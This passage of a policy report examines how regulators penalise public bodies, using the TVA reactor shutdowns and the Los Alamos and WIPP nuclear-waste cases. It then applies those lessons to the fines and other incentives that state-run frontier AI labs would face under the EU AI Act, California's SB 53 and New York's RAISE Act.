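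A shutdown also stays in force if the regulator does nothing, because the reactor can't restart without its approval. If the regulator instead relies on a fine and never issues it, the public body's violation continues. In Konisky and Teodoro's terms, a shutdown moves much of the cost of acting, K, from the regulator to the operator, which should reduce the leniency they found towards public bodies.

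There is some evidence that public and private reactors were treated equally. *Browns Ferry Unit 2*, a history of one TVA reactor, lists twelve other reactors that had outages of more than a year between 1985 and 1990. Four belonged to TVA and most of the rest to private companies. Reactors can stay out of service for many reasons, so the list doesn't prove equal treatment, but public ownership didn't get TVA's reactors back into service quickly.

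### What the shutdown cost TVA

Replacing Sequoyah's output with power from coal and hydroelectric plants cost $400,000 a day. Ordinary nuclear-safety fines are much smaller. The Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories, can fine the contractors that run them. GAO's *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program* (1999) reports that DOE assessed a little over $1.8 million in penalties from 33 enforcement actions between 1996 and 1999. Sequoyah's shutdown cost that much in less than five days, even without adjusting for inflation.

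In May 1988, the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on Tennessee Valley Authority* (1988) set out what TVA had to do before restarting Sequoyah's second reactor. If the daily cost had stayed the same until then, the total would have been about $400 million. TVA has no shareholders, so its electricity customers would normally pay a cost like that.

*Browns Ferry Unit 2* puts the cost of restarting that reactor at nearly $1.3 billion. Much of this presumably went on repairs and training, which TVA needed anyway to comply, so it would be wrong to count the whole sum as a penalty.

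The NRC could have closed TVA's reactors at any time in the years when their safety ratings were poor, but the threat of a shutdown had not deterred TVA. The shutdown did not bring quick improvement either. In 1987, two years after Browns Ferry closed, 28 percent of its key staff were unqualified for their duties. In 1988 and 1989 the plant was still breaking fire rules introduced after a fire there in 1975. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on Tennessee Valley Authority* (1989) listed problems that TVA still had to resolve at the second reactor, which restarted in May 1991.

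But if the NRC had only fined TVA, the reactor could have run for those six years with the same staff and the same fire risk. The shutdown protected the public while TVA was slow to improve, whether or not anybody at TVA minded the cost.

Browns Ferry's first reactor reopened in 2007 after being shut for 22 years, according to Electricity Forum. NS Energy explains that the restart needed the NRC's approval and the support of a special oversight panel. TVA's own choices account for part of the delay, because its board did not approve the restart until 2002. Nuclear Engineering International reported an estimated cost of $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion, which included raising the reactor's capacity by more than a fifth.

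### Sixty years without a competitor

When a government hires an outside organisation to run a site, it can pay that organisation less or hire a different one. The University of California had run Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that developed the atomic bomb, since 1943. It had never had to compete for the contract, as a committee chairman complained at a U.S. House hearing (2003).

The university was also exempt from DOE's nuclear-safety fines. Congress exempted nonprofit contractors when it created the fines in 1988, because the government then only reimbursed their costs and a fine would have come out of their own assets. By 2001 almost all of them could earn a fee on top of their costs, and GAO told legislators that the reason for the exemption no longer applied. By 1999, exempt contractors had avoided about $605,000 of the $1.8 million in penalties.

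DOE wanted to keep and extend the exemption. GAO objected in *Nuclear Safety* that contract mechanisms had fallen short in dealing with safety problems, and that other regulators did collect penalties from nonprofit organisations. Congress removed the exemption in 2005, as GAO (1999) had recommended. DOE (2007) said it would have fined the university $1.1 million, the largest penalty in the programme's history, for violations at Los Alamos if the exemption had not still applied when they happened.

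After reports of theft, fraud and security lapses at Los Alamos, DOE (2003) announced that it would open the University of California's contract to run the laboratory to competition when it expired in 2005. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham held the university responsible for "systemic management failures". But DOE did not cancel the contract early, because that might have disrupted the laboratory's work and hurt morale, according to Government Executive's *Contract to run Los Alamos lab to go up for bids* (2003).

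DOE had some reason to worry about changing contractors. About two dozen scientists at the two laboratories the university ran had designed or tested a nuclear weapon. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that a university official told Congress many of them were not prepared to go through a change of contractor. The official was defending his employer's contract, but if he was right, DOE could not easily have replaced those scientists.

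The government then raised the annual fee about ninefold, to as much as $79 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Power and Money in Los Alamos Contract*. The Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos* reported that the university teamed up with the engineering company Bechtel and others, and beat a joint bid from Lockheed and the University of Texas. The university, which DOE had blamed, therefore stayed at Los Alamos as part of a consortium called Los Alamos National Security. It could now earn or lose far more than before, and it was no longer exempt from fines.

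In theory, this arrangement should deter strongly. The earlier inequality was (1 − a)c < (1 − b)pF, where a is the government's share of compliance costs and b is its share of penalties. If DOE reimburses safety work and does not refund a lost fee, a is 1 and b is 0. The left side is then zero, so the contractor should take any safety measure that makes losing its fee even slightly less likely. But the inequality leaves out time and attention. The fee depended on several areas of performance, and extra safety checks can delay other work that earns money.

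### A drum bursts underground

In 2014 an accident tested this arrangement at another site in New Mexico, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant near Carlsbad. The plant is the only deep underground repository for American defence waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. Workers place the waste in rooms cut into salt more than 2,000 feet down. DOE owns the plant, and a contractor called Nuclear Waste Partnership ran it at the time.

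On 5 February 2014 a truck carrying salt caught fire underground. Nine days later, in an unrelated accident, a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst open. According to the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2014), the laboratory had packed it with materials that react with each other, using unapproved treatment procedures. The reaction produced heat, and the rising pressure forced off the lid and threw out the contents, which caught fire.

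The ventilation system let a small amount of radioactive material reach the surface, and twenty-one workers received low doses of radiation. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (2016) reports that DOE's investigators also blamed worn equipment, the design of the ventilation system and poor safety management at the repository. Their three reports made 100 recommendations.

DOE paid Los Alamos National Security $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million for that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). It also refused to extend the contract by a year and took back an extension the contractor had already earned, ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 3* reported. Nuclear Waste Partnership lost about $7.6 million, or 93 percent of its available fee.

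DOE could also have fined both contractors, but it proposed no fines because it had already cut their fees and shortened the Los Alamos contract (DOE's *Department of Energy Cites Nuclear Waste Partnership, LLC*). The Los Alamos contractor lost $57 million, about 50 times the fine that would have set a record in 2007.

Even so, the loss was small compared with the damage. The Los Angeles Times estimated that the accident would cost close to $1 billion, including delays to clean-up projects around the country. A contractor can lose its fee only once a year, so after a disaster in February it has little left to lose until the next year. Some nuclear scientists also thought the cut was pointless. James Conca, a scientific adviser on nuclear waste, blamed the accident on one person's mistake and said that taking the profit "doesn't fix anything".

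DOE had been less strict in an earlier review, when it waived the rules and extended the contracts for Los Alamos and another weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, although neither had met all its targets, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 4*. The next year it raised the standard and neither laboratory got an extension. A contractor that has seen DOE waive one missed target may well expect another waiver, which weakens the threat of losing an extension just as a low chance of punishment weakens a fine.

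### New Mexico's penalties become roads

New Mexico, which had issued the hazardous-waste permits for both sites, brought its own penalties in December 2014. They were $36.6 million for 24 violations at Los Alamos and $17.7 million for 13 at the repository, according to OK Energy Today's *Feds Settle Nuclear Violations with New Mexico* (2016).

Congress had allowed hazardous-waste fines against federal agencies in 1992, but DOE and the Los Alamos contractor still argued that the state had no jurisdiction to impose the penalty there. When the talks seemed to be breaking down, Ryan Flynn, the state official in charge, threatened further penalties (Fox News' *DOE to fund $73M in infrastructure projects to settle nuke dispute*).

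In January 2016 the two sides settled. DOE and its contractors agreed to fix the permit violations and to fund public works instead of paying the $54.3 million in penalties. DOE's *U.S. Department of Energy and New Mexico Finalize $74M Settlement Agreements* lists the projects:

| Project | Cost, in millions |
|---|---|
| Repairs to New Mexico roads that carry waste to the repository | $34 |
| DOE-owned roads at Los Alamos that carry the same waste | up to $12 |
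| Water pipes and meters at Los Alamos | $10 |
| Structures to slow storm water in nearby canyons | $7.5 |
| An emergency centre near the repository, which DOE would run | $4 |
| Outside reviews of environmental compliance every three years | $3 |
| Storm water sampling and monitoring | $2.5 |
| Training for local emergency crews | $1 |

The projects were worth nearly $20 million more than the penalties, but some of them benefited DOE. Greg Mello of the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog group, told KSL that DOE and its contractors had "completely rolled the state", since they were the ones who used the roads. The emergency centre was already finished when the agreement became final, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Settlement over WIPP and LANL violations finalized* (2016). However, DOE may have built it because of an outline deal reached the previous April.

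If DOE would have spent about $20 million of the $74 million anyway, the settlement cost it no more than the original penalties. Its own roads and the emergency centre account for $16 million. New Mexico did at least get the promised road repairs, since DOE's *Certificate of Completion for Settlement Agreement and Stipulated Final Order* covers the $34 million project.

### Who felt each loss

Flynn said that a large part of the settlement money came from the fee DOE had withheld from the Los Alamos contractor, and that none came from the two sites' operating or clean-up budgets. Fox News reported that DOE would take the rest from its other sites. KSL reported that DOE would ask for money in future federal budgets to cover any shortfall.

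The table adds the cost of reopening the repository.

| Loss | Amount | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced fee at Los Alamos | about $57 million | The consortium's members, including Bechtel and the University of California |
| Reduced fee at the repository | about $7.6 million | Nuclear Waste Partnership |
| Public works | $74 million | DOE, mostly out of the fees it had withheld |
| Work needed to restart limited disposal | estimated at $244 million | Federal taxpayers, through DOE's budget |
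| Extra operating costs in 2016 because the restart was late | $61.6 million | Federal taxpayers, through DOE's budget |

The two fee reductions total $64.6 million, so DOE had to find only about $9.4 million more for the public works. New Mexico meant its penalties for DOE as well as its contractors, but the contractors in effect paid most of the money. DOE lost the chance to spend the withheld fees on something else, but neither site had to cut its own work to pay.

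The extra operating costs are an example of a soft budget constraint, because the parent government covered the whole cost of the delay. DOE first estimated that running the repository in fiscal year 2016 would cost $130.6 million. After missing its restart date, it told Congress's budget committees that it needed more and received $192.1 million.

The closure harmed DOE much more than New Mexico's penalties did, because money could not make up for it. The repository stopped accepting waste in February 2014 and resumed only in January 2017, at a reduced rate (GAO). Meanwhile, other DOE sites could not send their waste there, and DOE struggled to meet clean-up deadlines it had agreed with several states.

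### When few organisations want the job

The fee cut did not end the safety problems at Los Alamos. DOE called a 2017 mishap a "near miss to a fatality". According to Oswald (2019), in *LANL's ex-operator cited for another safety violation*, a series of such problems led DOE to put the contract out to bid again. The consortium did not apply and left at the end of October 2018. DOE issued its notice of violation for the 2017 mishap that December, after the consortium's contract had ended.

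GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2022) found that the new contractor had improved the laboratory's safety reporting, among other things, but that several incidents and injuries had still occurred. This is modest evidence that changing the contractor helped. A new contractor takes over the same old buildings and most of the same staff, which limits how quickly it can make changes.

The threat of replacement also depends on having another contractor to hire. GAO's *Department of Energy Contracting* (2023) found that DOE received more than one offer in almost all the competitions for its largest contracts between 2015 and 2020, but that fewer organisations bid to run its sites than bid for its other work. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reported that the 15 contracts GAO studied received a median of three offers, and that one of them received only one. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security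 & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 09* reported that about half of DOE's 2015 spending on running its sites went to contracts awarded without competition or after a single offer.

A contractor that expects no rival can perform badly and still keep the work. The government can still cut its fee, but bidders can raise their price to cover that risk. A contractor that expects to lose 90 percent of its fee once every ten years will lose 9 percent a year on average, so it can ask for a fee about 10 percent higher to make up for this. If nobody else wants the job, the government has to pay the higher fee. The contractor still has a reason to be careful, because in any given year it earns more if it avoids an accident.

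### Money with conditions

A regulator can fine a public body and suspend part of the fine on condition that the body fixes the fault. In the filter example, it could fine the plant 6 million, collect 1 million now, and drop the other 5 million if the plant installs a filter by a deadline. Because the regulator already knows about the fault, a plant that misses the deadline has a chance close to 1 of having to pay the 5 million, instead of 0.2. The plant would buy the filter for 1 million even if the parent government refunded almost four-fifths of the suspended fine.

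A suspended fine is good at getting faults fixed once inspectors find them but bad at preventing them, because a plant that expects one has less reason to act before inspectors arrive. If inspectors catch it, the plant pays 1 million in cash and 1 million for the filter. With a one-in-five chance of that, waiting costs 0.4 million on average, compared with 1 million for buying the filter now.

There is little direct evidence on suspended fines for public bodies. In the closest case, the Californian district of Soda Springs complied while regulators suspended most of its fines until a deadline, but a single case can't show whether the deadline was the reason.

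If a public body must spend its fine on fixing the fault, it also loses little money by waiting. Colfax, the small town that put its fines towards a new treatment plant, needed the plant anyway. This option is more useful for a town that cannot afford the repair than for one that has put it off. New Mexico's settlement was tied even less closely to the fault, because most of the money went on roads and water rather than the packing of waste drums.

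A parent government can also release money in stages. DOE does this for large construction projects, which have to pass five approval points. The repository's new ventilation system had to go through this process, but the work to reopen the repository did not, because DOE classed the reopening as an operation. GAO found in a 2016 report that neither project went well.

DOE planned to reopen the repository by March 2016, although its own risk analysis put the chance of meeting that date at less than 1 percent. Officials told the senior managers who approved the schedule that it was "aggressive" but did not mention the 1 percent figure, because they thought the managers would not understand the terminology. Without that figure, the managers' approval could not work as a check on the schedule.

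The ventilation system passed its first two approval points even though independent reviewers had found that DOE had not properly compared the costs and benefits of the options. The reviewers recommended a proper comparison, but DOE chose a design without one because no rule required it. GAO also noted that DOE has a history of exceeding its estimates and then setting new ones. Approval points do little to discipline a project if it can miss its target and get a new one.

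The ventilation case shows only that staged approval can fail, and GAO did not test whether such approval generally improves conduct. The evidence is better where an outsider controls the money. Most of Idaho's counties improved their jails when an insurance pool made full cover conditional on improvements, and Poland abolished its disciplinary chamber for judges when EU recovery money was at stake. In both cases, the payer could withhold money without harming its own work. DOE needed the repository open, so withholding money from the project would also have hurt DOE.

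### Can anybody close an essential service?

The two shutdowns suggest that a regulator's ability to enforce a licence by closing a service people need depends on what the users can do in the meantime. Sequoyah's customers kept their electricity because TVA could use its coal and hydroelectric plants. The waste repository had no substitute, but the waste could stay where it was for three years, at some cost. A regulator couldn't close a city's water supply or most emergency hospitals in the same way, because people can't wait for those services.

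A regulator can restrict part of a public service even when people depend on it too much for the regulator to shut it down. For example, it might forbid a city sewage works from connecting new houses until the works has repaired its plant. Property developers would then put pressure on the council, and existing users would keep their service.

A government can also replace a facility's contractor instead of closing the facility. Los Alamos stayed open while DOE replaced the organisation running it, much as a hospital stays open when a minister dismisses its chief executive. This suits essential services better than closure does, provided that another capable operator wants the job.

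Closing an important site can also make it less safe, because managers hurry to reopen it. A shutdown is safer when an outside regulator decides when it ends. DOE set its own deadline of March 2016 for reopening the repository, and in May 2015 a DOE assessment found that pressure to meet it had contributed to poor safety practices in the recovery work. Sequoyah's managers must have felt similar pressure, with replacement power costing $400,000 a day, but they couldn't restart the reactors until the NRC was satisfied.

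The parent government may still overrule the regulator, as Congress did when it exempted the Tellico Dam from the law that had stopped it. Congress could have exempted TVA's reactors in the same way, but they stayed shut for years. One likely reason is that politicians who reopened a reactor against the NRC's advice would share the blame for any accident, whereas few voters would blame anyone for the loss of a small fish.

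Overruling a shutdown also tends to attract attention. The Senate held a recorded vote on the Tellico exemption, whereas the extra $61.6 million for the waste repository came through the ordinary budget process, where few people outside the committees would have noticed it.

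## What penalties would a state AI lab face under current law?

A state AI lab builds frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, under government ownership or direct government control. Legislators wrote the first AI laws mainly for companies, and several of the penalties depend on how much the offender earns, which for a state AI lab might be nothing. The text of the laws makes some of the consequences for such a lab clear, but others depend on interpretations that no court has tested.

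### Government AI projects in 2026

The closest thing the United States has to a state AI lab is the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy (DOE), which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. According to the Institute for Progress' *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, the mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, partly by building a shared platform of data and AI tools.

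So far the Department of Energy (DOE) has relied heavily on models companies built. DOE's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes AI agents that run on the best reasoning models from American industry and on models that DOE and its nuclear weapons agency have tuned for their own work. The physics organisation AIP reports that four national laboratories received $40 million for a cloud service to host and distribute AI models and scientific data. AIP also describes a consortium that will build "self-improving" models for science.

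In August 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) announced a line of open-weight foundation models, which are general models that anybody will be able to download, run and adapt. It is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with a private company called Arcee (Department of Energy, 2026). The government is directing this work, but it falls short of a state AI lab because the models are meant for scientific research and DOE's agents still depend on companies for their most capable models.

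The federal government could take a larger role in AI. On 4 October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, named with his administration's new official term for AI, and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. The force coordinates policy and does not build models. It will consult groups including AI companies, consumers and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to recommend what part the federal government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

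### The exclusion for military work

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, would apply to any lab that offers its models in the EU, unless one of the Act's exclusions covers the work. The most important exclusion is in Article 2(3). According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation does the work. A defence ministry's lab would therefore face no fine under the Act for building a system that only plans military supply routes, and neither would a company doing the same work.

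The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, which no longer covers a system if the lab also gives it to hospitals. A state AI lab would probably want its models to serve many parts of government, so it could not rely on the exclusion for everything it did.

It is less clear whether the Act also excludes the model inside an excluded system. The Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from the AI systems that people build with it, and this part of Article 2(3) mentions only systems. The European Commission could therefore argue that the Act's rules for models still apply to a military lab. The government would reply that, under the same article, the Act cannot affect member states' powers over national security. The government's argument looks stronger, but no court has ruled on it.

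Involving private companies could also weaken a state lab's national security exclusion from the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* cites state surveillance cases in which the EU's Court of Justice held that EU rules apply when a government pursues national security by imposing obligations on private companies in an area that EU law covers. Government practices that involve no private company can fall outside those rules. Vogiatzoglou thinks a future ruling might bring the AI Act into line with these cases, and that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. On that view, a lab staffed entirely by a ministry would be less likely to be covered by the Act than one that compelled companies to hand over data or computing power.

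Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Genesis-Science-1 may not qualify, because DOE wants both industry and researchers to adapt its models for a wide range of uses.

### Who could fine a lab in Europe?

Public ownership doesn't exempt a lab from the Act. The Act's definition of a "provider", which Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, includes a public authority, agency or other body. It covers anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". A lab that never releases its model may not be a provider, even though the model can cause harm inside the lab.

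The literal definition could cover DOE if the department offered Genesis-Science-1 in Europe under its own name. But countries are generally immune from penalties in each other's courts for acts of government, so the Commission might be unable to collect a fine.

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the power to fine providers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently break the rules. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Offences include giving the Commission misleading information, refusing it access to a model for an evaluation, and ignoring a measure it has requested. The provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

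The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until Article 101 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

For AI systems, such as a chat assistant built on the lab's model, national regulators have the main power to fine. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that each member state must set its own penalties and notify the Commission of them. Article 99(8) of the Act lets each state decide how far its regulators may fine its own public bodies. The GDPR gives states the same choice, and Ireland capped fines for most public bodies at €1 million while Austria exempted them entirely.

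A week before the August 2025 deadline, 21 of the 27 EU member states had not submitted a law implementing the AI Act, and 13 had not announced which authorities would enforce it, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025). These laws could also include harsher penalties than fines. A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, recognises that national penalties may be criminal. A criminal penalty might apply to an official personally, if national law allows it.

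The choice in Article 99(8) appears in the article on national penalties, and Article 101, which covers the Commission's fines, has nothing like it. The natural reading is that a government can exempt its lab from fines by its own regulator but not by the Commission. Suppose a national lab in a country that exempts public bodies releases a model and a chat assistant based on it, and both break the rules. The national regulator could not fine the lab over the assistant, but the Commission could fine it over the model. A government might argue that Article 99(8) was meant to cover all fines on its public bodies, but nobody has yet tested that argument.

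A Commission fine would also normally go to the EU budget rather than to the member state. This gives the parent government a financial reason to make the lab comply, though €15 million is a small sum for a government that can afford frontier AI.

### A lab owned by the EU itself

If the EU ran the lab through one of its own agencies, its regulator would be the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees AI at the EU's institutions, agencies and bodies, according to the EDPS's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Under Article 100, it can fine them up to €1.5 million for a prohibited use of AI, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, and up to €750,000 for other breaches. A company can face a fine of €35 million or 7 percent of its turnover for a prohibited use. DATUREX's *Administrative fines on Union institutions, bodies, offices and agencies* attributes the low limits for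 EU bodies to their being funded by taxpayers.

Article 100 also limits the effect of the fines it allows. According to *Administrative fines on Union institutions, bodies, offices and agencies*, fines go into the EU's general budget and must not affect the effective operation of the body that pays them. An EU agency funded from that budget would therefore be paying its own funder, which could return the money the following year. A fine large enough to make the agency cut back its work could be unlawful. This protects public services, but it means most of the deterrence has to come from the reprimand issued with the fine.

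The Act does not make clear whether an EU lab that released a general-purpose model would fall under Article 100, Article 101 or both. The definition of a provider is wide enough to include an EU agency. If Article 101 applied, the Commission would have to fine a body it might have proposed, funded and helped to govern. This is a stronger form of the conflict Konisky and Teodoro describe between a regulator and a public body it depends on.

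### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is the clearest example of a state law on frontier AI. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Every frontier developer must publish certain facts about each new model it releases, must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

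The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only against "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

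Because of the revenue threshold, a lab with no revenue could have duties under SB 53 without any penalty for ignoring them. If thieves stole its model and used it to kill people, the lab would have to report the theft, but the state could not fine it for failing to do so. The whistleblower protections are stronger. They cover safety staff at every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, seek an injunction and recover legal fees.

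How SB 53 would treat a state AI lab depends largely on the lab's legal form. There are three likely cases.

If the lab were part of a federal department, the Fernald ruling would protect it from California's fines, because Congress has not consented to such fines under AI laws. The lab might not even count as a "person" under SB 53, which does not define the word.

If the lab were a separate government corporation, it would be easier to treat as a "person" under SB 53. It might still have no revenue, since the law does not say whether money from a government budget counts. California could argue that the federal government is an affiliate because it controls the lab, and that federal tax receipts far exceed $500 million. But affiliates must also be "persons," and the federal government may not be one. A corporation created by Congress might also have immunity.

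California would have a better chance of enforcing SB 53 if a contractor ran the lab, as at Los Alamos. The operator would be a private organisation, and a large parent company's revenue could put it over the law's threshold. However, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If the government's contract forbade the operator to publish anything about the model, the operator would not have to publish the safety framework. SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it. A federal agency could therefore use the terms of its contract to limit what SB 53 requires of the contractor.

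Some public bodies could meet the revenue test. SB 53 calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would be housed within the University of California if possible and go ahead only if legislators fund it. The university's revenue, which includes hospital income and tuition, is far above $500 million. If it trained a frontier model on the cluster, it could be a large developer, but to penalize it, the state's attorney general would have to sue the state's own university.

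New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses a similar revenue threshold. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Federal bodies would have the same immunity under it.

### What happens when a lab has no revenue

Suppose a state AI lab in Europe has a budget of €5 billion a year and no turnover. Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine it up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lab's maximum fine is therefore €15 million, or 0.3 percent of its annual budget. A company with a turnover of €5 billion could be fined up to €150 million.

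The €15 million limit makes sense for small companies. Three percent of a start-up's turnover might be trivial, but €15 million would be a serious loss for a firm that spends €20 million a year. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The rule works badly for an organisation with a very large budget and little or no turnover.

Suppose a rule requires safety testing that costs €20 million, and the Commission punishes one violator in five with the largest fine allowed, which is €150 million for the company and €15 million for the state lab. The company's expected fine is €30 million, so it does the tests. The state lab's is only €3 million. Even if the Commission inspected more and caught the lab every time, the €15 million fine would still be less than the cost of the tests, unless the Commission fined the lab again for continuing to break the rule.

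If the parent government refunded half of each fine, the state lab's expected loss would fall to €1.5 million.

The table compares the maximum penalties for a company with sales of 5 billion and a state AI lab with a budget of 5 billion but no revenue. Amounts are in euros for the EU and dollars for the American states.

| Law | Company | State AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | €150 million | €15 million |
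| EU AI Act, Article 100 (EU-run labs only) | Does not apply | €750,000, or €1.5 million for a prohibited practice |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None, unless an affiliate's revenue counts |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | None, unless an affiliate's revenue counts |

The American penalties are tiny even for the company, since a $1 million fine is 0.02 percent of its sales. Any company that obeys SB 53 is probably more worried about a public lawsuit or being caught breaking its own published promises than about the fine. A state AI lab might also avoid such a lawsuit.

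Not all of this gap comes from public ownership. A private lab that has raised €5 billion from investors but sells very little would also face a maximum fine of €15 million. But its investors would lose the money and could replace its managers. A government corporation that earned €2 billion a year by selling access to its models would have turnover like any company's, and the Commission could fine it up to €60 million.

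A ceiling based on spending would treat the two kinds of lab alike, since 3 percent of a €5 billion budget is also €150 million, but the parent government could still refund the fine.

### Rules for American federal agencies

Instructions from the president's staff govern much of what federal agencies do with AI. In April 2025, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the requirements, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

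This resembles the shutdown of the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors, except that an outside regulator decided when the reactors could restart. Here the official who can waive the requirements works for the agency that wants to use the AI. The agency must report its waivers to the budget office, so there is some outside scrutiny.

The memorandum would also fail to cover much of what a state AI lab does. Its safeguards depend on how an agency uses AI, so they do little to address a lab that trains a dangerous model or fails to protect it from theft. The memorandum also excludes AI in national security systems, where a federal frontier lab might do much of its work.

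The newest federal commitment is the White House accord of September 2026, which Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed. The companies agreed to voluntary standards and to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as intended. They also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord has no legal force, so a company that breaks it faces no penalty under it. It also sets no standards for the government's own AI work, so it would not require DOE to let an auditor in if DOE built a frontier model.

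## Which incentives could replace fines at a state AI lab?

Under the EU's AI Act, a state AI lab with no revenue could pay at most €15 million for breaking the rules on models, and California and New York might not be able to fine it at all. To make such a lab careful, a government would have to threaten something else. Governments have cut fees, shut reactors and dismissed managers in other sectors, but there is no record yet of how a state lab building frontier models would respond to such measures. Any forecast has to be inferred from hospitals, reactors and weapons laboratories, though it can be partly checked against the behaviour of private AI companies in 2026.

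### What would the lab's leaders mind losing?

Much of the debate about state AI labs concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, according to Lawfare. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, expects that an American project's main goal would be to reach AGI before the country's adversaries do. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which discusses how to run a national project, calls speed an "imperative" because Chinese labs are genuine contenders.

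If that is the goal, the leaders will probably care most about staying ahead of rivals, and about other things partly because they help with that. Computing power is the clearest example. Training, research and safety checks all share the same limited supply of chips. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's most capable models takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running them. A lab that did less monitoring would have more computing power for research.

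Money matters less to a director who cannot keep it, but the lab needs it to buy chips and pay staff. Skilled staff are scarce and can resign. Money and staff both depend on political backing, because the parent government can replace the director or close the lab. Permission to continue is an incentive only if somebody can refuse it. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that a US executive order has ruled out mandatory licensing before new models are released.

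### Four tests

A substitute for fines can fail in the same four ways that have weakened penalties on other public bodies. It may threaten something the lab's leaders don't value. The parent government may quietly undo it, as Chicago did when it covered its police department's settlements. It may depend on publicity, which a secret project will not get. It may give people a reason to hide incidents, as the threat of dismissal did in some English hospitals.

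So there are four questions to ask of any candidate:

1. Does it touch something the leaders value?
2. Can the parent government quietly undo it?
3. Does it work under secrecy?
4. Does it reward hiding incidents?

A €15 million fine is a weak incentive for a state AI lab because it is a tiny share of a frontier lab's budget and the parent government can refund it. If the lab's work is secret, the fine may be secret too, so it would not embarrass the lab. If the lab's own reports lead to fines, its managers also have a small reason to report less.

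### A €15 million fine and a one-month halt

Suppose a state lab in Europe spends €5 billion a year, or about €13.7 million a day. The fine equals about 26 hours of spending. If a regulator could instead stop the lab's work for a month, salaries, buildings and chips would still cost much the same, so the lab would spend about €417 million and get nothing for it. That is almost 28 times the fine.

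A real halt would probably be narrower. If it stopped only the training and testing of the newest models, and 60 percent of the lab's spending still produced useful work, the lab would waste about €167 million, or 11 times the fine.

In the earlier example, where safety tests cost €20 million and the lab had a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the €15 million fine was too small to make the lab do the tests. The expected cost of the halt is about €83 million if all work stops and €33 million if 40 percent of it does. Both are more than the tests cost, so the lab does the tests. A complete halt of a little over a week would be enough to make the lab do them.

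The parent government can reimburse a fine more easily than it can make up for a lost month of work. To fit a year's work into the other 11 months, the lab would need about 9 percent more chips and staff, costing roughly another €417 million. The chips might not be available at any price. Legislators might overlook an extra €15 million in the budget, but they are much more likely to ask about an extra €417 million.

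Leading labs can pause training and resume it. In September 2026 OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A complete stop of that length would waste about €150 million at the lab in the example. But OpenAI chose to stop, so its pause doesn't show whether the threat of a compulsory pause would have made it more careful beforehand.

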